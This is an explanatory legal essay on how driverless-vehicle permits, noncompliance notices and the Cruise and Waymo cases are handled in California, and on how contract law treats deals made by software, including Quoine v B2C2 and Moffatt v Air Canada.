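Heavy self-driving trucks, which California previously did not allow on its roads, need 500,000 miles of testing at each stage. The rules in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allow up to 400,000 of those miles to be driven in other states. A company that already has a permit needs another 25,000 miles of testing (250,000 for trucks) before it adds a new area or type of road, or raises its vehicles' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

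The mileage requirement is too low to show that a car is safe. Americans have roughly one injury crash for every two million miles they drive, so a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would probably finish 50,000 miles without one. The test miles can still expose a system that brakes at shadows or gets stuck at junctions.

The more important requirement is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It must cover hardware and software failures, situations the system handles badly even when nothing has failed, the AI itself, cybersecurity, and day-to-day operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case, and it approves the application only if it is satisfied that the vehicles don't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define that risk by comparison with a human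 driver, so the DMV has more discretion than it would under the British formula.

### The hotline and emergency zones

A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way, but a driverless car may not recognize the signal. In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance and other emergency vehicles after a gunman killed three people outside a bar, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

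A 2024 California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), sets rules for companies that run vehicles with no human driver inside. Since 1 July 2026, these companies have had to keep a telephone line for emergency services, which a human must answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice link, so that a police officer standing beside it can reach the same staff just as quickly. Those staff must be able to stop the vehicle, move it as the officer directs, or let the officer move it. The voice-link rules exempt heavy commercial trucks.

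An emergency official can also use a geofencing message to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area for a stated time. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. This deadline does not apply to clearing the area, which could take much longer if a car is stuck in traffic.

The requirement to answer calls from the fire brigade within 30 seconds applies to driverless vehicles but not to human drivers. It makes up for the fact that these vehicles can't yet reliably interpret an officer's shouts and gestures.

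### What happens after a notice of noncompliance

The same statute gave San Bruno's officers something to write. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which the statute defines as whoever fitted the automated technology. The process runs as follows:

1. An officer sees an apparent traffic violation and confirms that the automated system was engaged. The notice records the violation, time, place and number plate.
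2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. An officer who didn't stop the car sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
3. The company reports the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer asked for a priority review because the car's behaviour looked dangerous.
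4. The DMV reviews the incident. It can demand video, sensor data and the braking and steering commands that the system issued.
5. If the company can't correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

A company that misses the reporting deadline also puts its permit at risk, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

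A notice is an allegation, and the manufacturer may contest it under the statute (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 38752*). The notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the statute doesn't provide for a fine.

| | Germany | Britain (from 2027, as planned) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands in for the driver | Nobody fully; a technical supervisor handles requests from the vehicle | The authorised self-driving entity | The manufacturer |
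| If the car runs a red light | The authority may act on the operating permit | The company may face an order, a fine or loss of authorisation | The police may send a notice, and the DMV may act on the permit |
| What the authorities check first | The vehicle and its operating area | The vehicle and the company behind it | Test miles and the safety case |

### Whether a notice is lenient

A person who runs a red light in California typically pays around $500 and gets a point on her licence. She can lose the licence if she gets four points in a year. If a Waymo runs a red light, the company receives a written notice but pays no fine.

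Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, originally wanted the police to be able to ticket driverless cars. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that legislators weakened the bill late in the process and acknowledged in their own analysis that it didn't establish what a notice would lead to. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, complained of unequal enforcement. Critics also pointed out that the bill set no consequence for a company that failed to report a notice, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. The DMV's rules have since set a consequence for failing to report.

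Ting defended the notices by saying they would give the DMV data it could use to adjust permits. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, partly agrees. He says in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company" and that keeping score might be enough, depending on how the DMV uses it.

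San Francisco can fine Waymo for parking violations, and issued it 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026 (Gazetteer SF, *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets*, 2026). That is about 80 tickets a week in 2025 and 145 a week in 2026. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each (Maxwell, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, 2026). Waymo's fleet was growing, so the higher rate doesn't prove that its cars park worse than before. But the fines haven't stopped the violations, and a company can treat them as a business expense.

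Losing its permit would cost Waymo far more than any traffic fine. The same software drives every car, so the DMV can respond to a fault in one by restricting them all, which it can't do to human drivers. On that view, notices are more like licence points than fines, but the possible penalty is much heavier.

The system's main weakness is that notices have no automatic consequence. A human driver knows the consequence of four points, but the rules don't specify how many notices lead to a permit review. A fixed threshold, perhaps a rate per million miles, would be fairer to large fleets than a simple count. The DMV could calculate this rate because companies must report their mileage every quarter. California could also add fines to the notice system, and a modest fine would at least answer the complaint about equal treatment.

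It is too early to judge the system by its results. The number of notices police have issued since July does not appear to be public. The DMV's two best-known actions against driverless car companies relied on its power over permits and didn't require a notice.

### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

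The car moved the second time because Cruise's system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and followed its routine for leaving the lane. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. It found that the cars weren't safe for the public. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video DMV officials first saw ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and hadn't pointed out the dragging.

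Cruise's chief executive then resigned, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The apparent cover-up probably did Cruise more damage than the crash. Under the new rules, misrepresentation is still a ground for immediate suspension, and the DMV can act against a company that submits misleading information in any report.

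In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had few options between doing nothing and suspending a permit. That August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order a company to limit its fleet size or restrict its operations by area, type of road, weather or time of day.

### The freeway ban on Waymo

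The DMV used the new power on 11 November 2026 to bar driverless cars from California's freeways under both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June because its cars had repeatedly driven past closed ramps into roadworks, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The company had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

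On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the DMV's account in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo came up behind the stopped cars and edged towards a gap beside the patrol vehicles until the officers closed it.

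The California DMV concluded that Waymo's earlier fixes hadn't worked and that its freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A finding of imminent hazard lets the DMV restrict a permit immediately instead of giving the usual 30 days' notice. A company can ask for a hearing within five days and must get one within 21, but the restriction applies in the meantime.

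Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hadn't hit anything, but it paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars still run on city streets, and it still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that the cars reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't said how long that will take.

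I think the DMV was right not to wait for a crash, because a road worker standing in a closed lane has no protection except the closure.

### Waymo's 82% figure

According to Potter, Waymo says that its cars, when operating without a human driver, have had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles would have had over the same distance.

Waymo's researchers explained their method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the fleet had covered 56.7 million miles. They count every crash in which anybody reported an injury, whoever was at fault, using the reports that Waymo must file with the federal safety regulator. They estimate the rate for ordinary drivers of passenger vehicles from police crash records and traffic volumes in the cities where Waymo operates. They weight that estimate towards the districts where Waymo drives most, because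 busy streets have more crashes per mile.

They also raise the human figures, since people don't report every crash to the police. The federal government estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the 100 human crashes in the example would fall to 68, and Waymo's 18 would still be about 74% fewer.

A better objection is that the comparison group includes drunk drivers and 15-year-old cars. Being safer than that group doesn't show that Waymo is as safe as a careful and competent driver in a new car, which is closer to what Britain will require. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars but didn't separate out careful drivers. It compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent human-driven models with modern safety equipment.

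Waymo also employs the people who do these analyses and supplies the mileage data. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the number of crashes more easily than the number of miles. The 2025 study covers too few miles to judge the worst outcomes. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would lead to fewer than one death.

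I don't think any of this overturns the main finding, and regulators shouldn't think so either. Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do.

The figure is much weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and paused them the following May, so most of its driverless miles were probably on other roads. The figure also leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures no one, so the three cars on Route 101 would not have affected it. A ban does harm if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, but nobody yet has the evidence to say whether human drivers crash more often than driverless cars on freeways.

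### International and federal rules

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats an automated driving system as meeting that requirement if it complies with national law and technical rules. The first UN regulation on automated driving, from 2021, covered only systems that keep a car in its lane and can hand control back to a person.

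In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a much broader draft regulation that covers automated driving systems in general, including those with no human driver. Its parent body planned to vote on the draft in June. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, run an audited safety management system, and monitor their vehicles after sale. There are two versions because European countries and Japan approve vehicles before sale, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own. Both versions leave each country to decide whom the police should punish when a vehicle runs a red light.

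In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but an automated driving system is arguably both vehicle and driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls and requires companies to report crashes, but it doesn't license driverless cars before they go on the road. It has begun revising the safety standards written on the assumption that a vehicle has a human driver, a problem that Casey and Lemley pointed out in 2020. If NHTSA rescinds its crash-reporting order, companies in California must keep sending the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the reports that the June 2025 version of the order required.

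Congress has been trying to pass a national law since 2017. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would require a safety case from every developer and let each manufacturer sell far more vehicles that depart from the standards written for human drivers. It would also limit the states' power to regulate how automated driving systems perform. No such bill appears to have become law. If one does, California could lose its own safety case requirement and perhaps part of its power to restrict permits. Its police could probably still report a car that runs a red light.

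## Contracts made by software

A contract is an agreement between people, and a program can't agree to anything. Legislators have mostly solved this problem by making contracts formed by software as valid as any others and binding whoever uses the software. American law adds one unequal rule, which helps people who make a mistake when ordering from a machine. Mistakes are much harder to deal with when two machines trade unsupervised.

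### Agreement without a second mind

A contract normally forms when one party makes an offer and another accepts it, which lawyers traditionally call a meeting of minds. If a bookshop's server accepts an order at 3 a.m., only the customer knows about the order. If the customer is also using a program, there may be no person on either side who knows about it.

A legal rule older than computers partly covers contracts made by software. English and American courts usually judge an agreement by what each party appeared to accept, not by what they privately thought. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by paying. The owner has agreed in advance to deal with anyone who pays the right amount.

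This works well for a machine with one product and one price. It is less convincing when a program chooses the supplier, the quantity and the price, since its user may never have thought about that deal. A company might then try to escape a bad bargain by arguing that no human intended it.

### Three statutes with nearly the same answer

The main American response to contracts made by software is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act's definition of an electronic agent covers automated tools that act without an individual's review.

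Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the commentary includes acts of the person's electronic agent. If a company programs its computer to order more stock when supplies run low, the purchase order is attributed to the company, just as if an employee had typed it.

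The drafters assumed that programs would act only within preset limits, but expected that this might change. Their commentary mentions programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and leaves courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. Today's AI agents probably fit the definition without much interpretation, because it depends on whether a human reviews the program's actions, not on how the program works.

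In 2011, Australia's Parliament added section 15C to the Electronic Transactions Act 1999. It is worded more cautiously than the American section, which states that a contract may form. Section 15C provides only that a contract is not invalid *solely* because no natural person reviewed or intervened in what the automated systems did. The practical difference is small, since a court in either country would still check for an offer, an acceptance and the other elements of a contract.

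UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted the newest text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts.

The version UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Its rule on validity resembles Australia's. It attributes an action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is no such procedure, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

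It can be unclear who "uses" a system, because many companies now contract through systems that someone else built and runs. The guide attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A shop that rents a sales bot would normally be bound by the bot's sales, but could still bring a separate claim against the supplier if the bot was defective.

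### An order for 100 chairs instead of 10

Suppose a woman wants ten garden chairs at $30 each but types 100 by mistake. The shop's website immediately charges her $3,000 instead of $300. An employee taking the order by phone might have asked whether she wanted 100 chairs.

Section 10 of the American act lets an individual undo a transaction in this situation, if the other side's electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of it, she must:

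- promptly tell the shop that she made an error and didn't intend to be bound
- take reasonable steps to return the chairs if they have arrived, following the shop's reasonable instructions
- not have used the chairs or received any benefit from them

The buyer can't keep ten chairs and send back ninety, because the section cancels the effect of the mistaken order rather than correcting it. She has to return all hundred and order again. The last condition also excludes many digital products. If she had bought a market report and read it, she would have received a benefit she couldn't give back.

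The shop can easily avoid the rule by showing a confirmation page with the quantity and total before it takes the order. She can then no longer rely on section 10, even if she clicks through the page without reading it, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. A waiver in the shop's terms and conditions would not exempt it from the rule.

If she had given the wrong number to a human clerk, she would have had to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. She would generally have had to show that the clerk had reason to know of her error or had caused it, or that holding her to the order would be unconscionable. That is harder than showing that a website had no confirmation page. The drafters justified the difference by pointing out that two people are more likely to catch an error before anyone acts on it.

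Australia has a similar rule in section 15D, taken from a 2005 UN convention. The rule lets a person withdraw the part of a message that contains the error, on similar conditions.

The woman loses the American protection if she has her own AI agent place the order. Section 10 covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. It doesn't apply if her agent changes ten to 100, because she didn't make the error, or if she mistakenly types 100 into her agent, because the agent is her own. In both cases she has to rely on the law of mistake, unless she and the shop had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and the shop failed to follow it. The drafters presumably didn't intend this gap, since few shoppers had agents in 1999. It will matter more as more people use agents to place their orders.

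### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes in contracts made between programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, using a program that continuously offered to buy and sell at prices based on those on other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own software to trade on the exchange.

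The trouble started with a change of passwords:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some login passwords but forgot to make the necessary changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer see outside prices and stopped placing orders in the market for ether and bitcoin.
2. By 19 April few orders were left. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. The exchange's software calculated from the remaining orders that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
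3. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. It now had too few to work with, so it used a fallback price that a director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed: 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
4. The two sides' orders matched in 13 trades. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12.

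Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's terms, which called a filled order "irreversible". Quoine had said on its website in March that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it hadn't given users enough notice to make this part of the contract.

That left the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

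### Whose knowledge counts

Four of the five judges held that valid contracts formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. They drew on a 2007 English case in which software issued policies using criteria that insurers had set, and the insurers were bound even before they knew about the policies.

The majority assessed knowledge by looking to the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's algorithm was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so its behaviour reflected his earlier choices. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that mistake. They also considered anything that he or anyone running the software learned up to the time of the trades. Otherwise a firm could discover somebody else's error and quietly leave its program running.

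Quoine lost on that test. The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the software working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely and knew nothing of Quoine's fault until afterwards. The majority added that the two customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which wasn't a mistake about a term of the contract.

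Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. The answer was easy, because Boonen had e-mailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning with the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them shouldn't commit people to deals that anyone would recognise as errors. He would have let the court set the trades aside, as long as this didn't harm innocent third parties.

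The majority thought this test artificial. The traders had chosen a system in which nobody would review a deal before it became final, and they hadn't bargained for a right to review it afterwards. Exchanges can include that right in their rules. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier ones. Certainty also matters because software acts quickly. B2C2's program had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

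The result seems fair between these two companies, since Quoine caused the problem and wrote the terms. It is less attractive as a general rule because, as Mance pointed out, the same thing could happen without anyone's fault, for example if a mouse ate through a cable.

### The same trades by a system that learns

The majority's rule covers only deterministic algorithms. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

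Suppose B2C2 had used a system trained on past trades to make money. It learns that offers far above the market price occasionally sell when few other orders are left, and it begins to place them. Nobody at B2C2 has chosen the price or noticed these offers. On 19 April the system sells ether for 10 bitcoin.

Under the majority's test, a court would find that the developers knew the system would look for profit but knew nothing about this price. No one running the system learned of Quoine's fault in time, so nobody had actual knowledge and the trades would stand.

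Quoine could argue that the developers should have known such a system might exploit other people's errors. The majority said that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. But Quoine would also have to prove unconscionable conduct, which is difficult if nobody knew what the system was doing. A court would treat a company that deliberately avoided finding out as if it had known. A company that simply didn't investigate would probably keep the money, so the rule gives companies a reason not to look closely at what their systems have learned.

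The word "deterministic" isn't quite the right test either. A trained neural network can be set to give the same output every time, which meets half of the court's description, although nobody chose the outputs and perhaps nobody could predict them. Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had picked the number 10, and he was also a director of B2C2. If a firm buys its trading system, the programmer works for another company and may never have heard of the exchange.

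Mance's test gives the same answer for both kinds of program because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew in advance, so I think it's the better starting point for learning systems. It works less well in closer cases. Every trader would recognise 250 times the market price as an error, but traders might disagree about a price 30% too high, and the parties would have to wait for a court to decide.

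### The Model Law on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL considered a rule for establishing a person's state of mind when a machine had acted. One suggestion was to infer that state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which somebody put it into operation. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because national laws have so many different tests for knowledge and intention.

It did include an optional rule in article 8. Under this rule, for example, a seller can't rely on an order placed by a buyer's system if the buyer could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. A buyer whose agent orders the wrong but plausible model of printer would still have to pay, because the seller would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

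Article 8 applies only to automated contracting, so a country that enacts it would have another rule that treats automated contracts differently from those made by humans. According to the guide, this departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same law whatever the medium. Some of those involved thought the article was unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with national contract law.

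The article is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, since it doesn't require proof of what a programmer foresaw. It still might not have helped Quoine, because the parties can agree otherwise, and B2C2 would have argued that everyone on the exchange had accepted that filled orders were irreversible. It is also unclear what a seller should "have known" if none of its staff were awake.

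### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can also be bound by what its software tells customers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded applications after travel.

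In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this a "remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

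The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, although commentators often describe the case as one in which a chatbot made a binding promise. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Another company could therefore defend itself by arguing that it had taken reasonable care, for example by testing its chatbot thoroughly. That defence wouldn't work against a contract claim, because a party generally has to keep its contracts however careful it was. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

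The customer's knowledge matters too. In 2023 a man got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in California to agree to sell him a car for $1. He plainly knew that the dealer didn't intend this, so he probably couldn't have enforced the deal under either the ordinary law of mistake or article 8. Moffatt, by contrast, had no reason to doubt a plausible statement about refunds.

### Proposals for AI agents

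Recent proposals focus on showing the other party whom an agent acts for and what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes that users issue their agents digital credentials, building on the technology that already lets an app read somebody's calendar. A credential would identify the agent, link it cryptographically to its user and list its permissions, such as a spending limit. A website could check the credential before dealing with the agent.

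This is a technical proposal, but it could settle some of the legal disputes above. If the woman's agent carried a credential with a $400 limit and ordered $3,000 worth of chairs, the shop could hardly say it had no reason to suspect an error. The shop's software could also reject the order, so no contract would form. Credentials would help less with errors within the limits, such as ordering ten chairs in the wrong colour.

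In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose registering AI agents as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. Machine-readable legal instruments would govern each agent, and software would check its actions against them as it operates. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that somebody authorised an agent, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority was valid, a problem they call the "legal attribution gap".

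For contracts, the problem seems to be more a lack of evidence than a lack of law. The American act and the Model Law already attribute a deal to whoever used the agent, but a seller may be unable to find out who that was. A register would help only if sellers refused to deal with unregistered agents, and it would require a new institution and some loss of privacy. It wouldn't decide whether a registered company should be held to a deal that its agent made by mistake.

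## What the eight bodies of law have in common and where they differ

All eight bodies of law put their duties on a person or a company. Contract law, for example, binds whoever uses the software. They have little else in common. This table gives the main rules in each area and which of the five usual reasons best explains them: cost, speed, the lack of a state of mind, indifference to penalties, or dignity.

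| Body of law | Trigger | Duty | Who bears it | Remedy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions in the EU | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Have a legal ground, explain the decision and usually offer human review | The controller, which can be a credit agency | Fines and compensation | Dignity |
| Human-review laws in Britain, Colorado and California | No meaningful human involvement; in Colorado, an output that materially influences the decision | Notify, explain and offer human review | The deployer | Mostly action by public authorities | Dignity |
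| Robocalls in the US | An artificial or prerecorded voice, or an autodialler | Get consent first | Whoever makes the call | $500 to $1,500 a call for the recipient | Cost |
| Automated buying | Getting round a ticket seller's controls; elsewhere, breaking a site's terms | Respect the limits, or stay out | The buyer or reseller, and perhaps the agent's developer | Civil penalties for tickets; contract claims and blocking elsewhere | Cost |
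| Disclosure that a speaker is a machine | Intent to mislead, a likelihood of misleading, or contact with people | Say that it is a machine | The business using it in California; the provider in the EU | Penalties that public authorities impose or seek | Dignity |
| Algorithmic trading | In the EU, software that sets part of an order; in the US, access to the market | Block bad orders automatically; in the EU, also test algorithms and have a kill function | The trading firm or broker | Regulators' fines | Speed |
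| Driverless vehicles | Nobody is driving | Get official permission and show that the vehicle is safe | Mostly the company behind the vehicle | Restriction or loss of the permission | Indifference to penalties |
| Contracts made by software | A program acts without anyone reviewing it | Keep the contract, and let customers correct mistakes | Whoever uses the program | Ordinary contract claims; a customer can undo some mistaken orders | No state of mind |

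### Where the duties fall and whom they protect

The law has always governed nonhuman actors through people, according to a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The examples range from Roman associations to modern corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality. Each had human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan worries that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable person behind them.

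Laws that require permission largely avoid this problem. California regulators know which company holds a robotaxi's permit before the car goes on the road. The robocall statute, by contrast, applies only after somebody has made a call, so the defendants in New Hampshire could argue about who had "initiated" it. Amazon and Perplexity similarly disputed who had accessed Amazon's servers.

Most of these laws make using a machine more burdensome. Contract law mainly removes an obstacle by making contracts made by software binding. Vehicle law does some of both. In Britain, for example, authorisation will impose heavy duties on the company but also make it legal for the vehicle to drive itself.

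The laws on decisions, calls and disclosure protect the person dealing with the machine, while trading controls protect the market as a whole and vehicle permits protect everyone on the road. It makes sense for regulators to enforce the trading and vehicle rules, because the harm may be spread over thousands of people or may not have happened yet. A job applicant in Colorado and a customer deceived by a bot in California must also rely on public officials, which makes less sense because both know what happened to them or could find out. By contrast, someone who receives a single robocall can sue for $500.

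### How triggers fail

A legal definition based on how a machine works becomes outdated when people build machines differently. After *Duguid*, the autodialler definition covers little of the equipment that telemarketers use. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading, by contrast, has come to cover most professional trading. This has done less harm than the narrow autodialler definition, because a limit on order size is useful whether a person or an algorithm places the order.

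A trigger that depends on the absence of a human has a different weakness, because a deployer can try to avoid it by adding one. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that Article 22 comes with no guidance on judging the quality of a human review. In the Uber case, it took an appeal court to decide that the company's human reviewers had only a symbolic role.

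AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a harder case, Nevada's plan to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. If the referee disagreed, the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The referee would have real authority to change the outcome, but little time to use it, and disagreeing would take more work than signing.

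Adding a nominal human to avoid rules on automation is cheap only where one person can cover many acts. A clerk can sign hundreds of loan refusals in a day. A robotaxi company could avoid the rules on empty cars by putting somebody behind every wheel, but it would then lose most of the savings from automation. Rules triggered by the absence of a human therefore work much better for cars than for decisions.

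Triggers based on effects or conduct have lasted longer. The term "artificial voice" still applies after 35 years because it describes what the recipient hears. But it also covers a call from someone's AI agent to a friend about dinner. Colorado's phrase "materially influences" would cover a referee like Nevada's, and also an employer whose careful reviewers happened to agree with the software. The BOTS Act covers human buyers as well as bots, but it might also cover a fan whose agent solves a puzzle to buy two tickets.

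This breadth matters more when the law imposes a heavier duty. A rule that requires a business to add one true sentence can cover nearly every chatbot without much harm. The robocall statute applies broadly, imposes a heavy duty and sets fixed damages, which helps explain why callers keep asking for exemptions.

### How well the five reasons fit

A program can repeat a call almost for free, which is a convincing reason for the robocall rules. Low cost is a less convincing reason to single out ticket-buying software, since Key Investment Group's alleged method didn't require a bot.

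The trading cases support the concern about speed. Knight's unwanted positions grew far faster than its staff could find the fault. *Quoine* supports the concern about states of mind, because the court had to decide whether there was a mistake, and whether anyone knew of it, in trades that nobody had watched. San Bruno's empty car supports the concern about penalties, since points on a licence don't deter software. San Francisco's parking tickets are evidence that small fines may not change a company's behaviour either, which is a reason to rely on permits.

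Protecting dignity is a reason that fits *SCHUFA*, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the Uber case, in which people wanted an explanation or a hearing. It also fits the disclosure laws, though cost is a better reason to require disclosure from bots that pose as a crowd.

The American customer's right to undo a mistaken order and California's emergency hotline for driverless cars don't fit any of the five. Both make up for a machine missing something a person would probably have noticed, such as an odd quantity or a firefighter waving. This reason for special rules is the most likely to disappear as the technology improves.

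### Abbott's case for equal treatment

In *The Reasonable Robot*, the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour without a good reason. His concern is that unequal rules push companies towards the worse performer; he isn't proposing rights for machines. An American company pays payroll taxes on an employee but not on a chatbot, so it may automate even if the chatbot costs slightly more before tax. Accident law pushes the other way, because a human driver is liable only for carelessness, while a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was.

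Abbott would judge human and machine drivers alike by whether a reasonable person would have done the same thing. If a machine failed that test, its manufacturer would pay. Once machines drive much better than people, he would hold people to the machine's standard. A person who hits a child running out at night might then be liable because an automated car would have stopped. In The Breaker's interview *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, he suggests that choosing to drive at all could become negligent.

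His test works well for the Cruise crash, because a court could compare the car with a reasonable driver without working out why the software failed. Citigroup's error also supports his argument, since a rule that required checks only on orders devised by machines would have missed a typing mistake.

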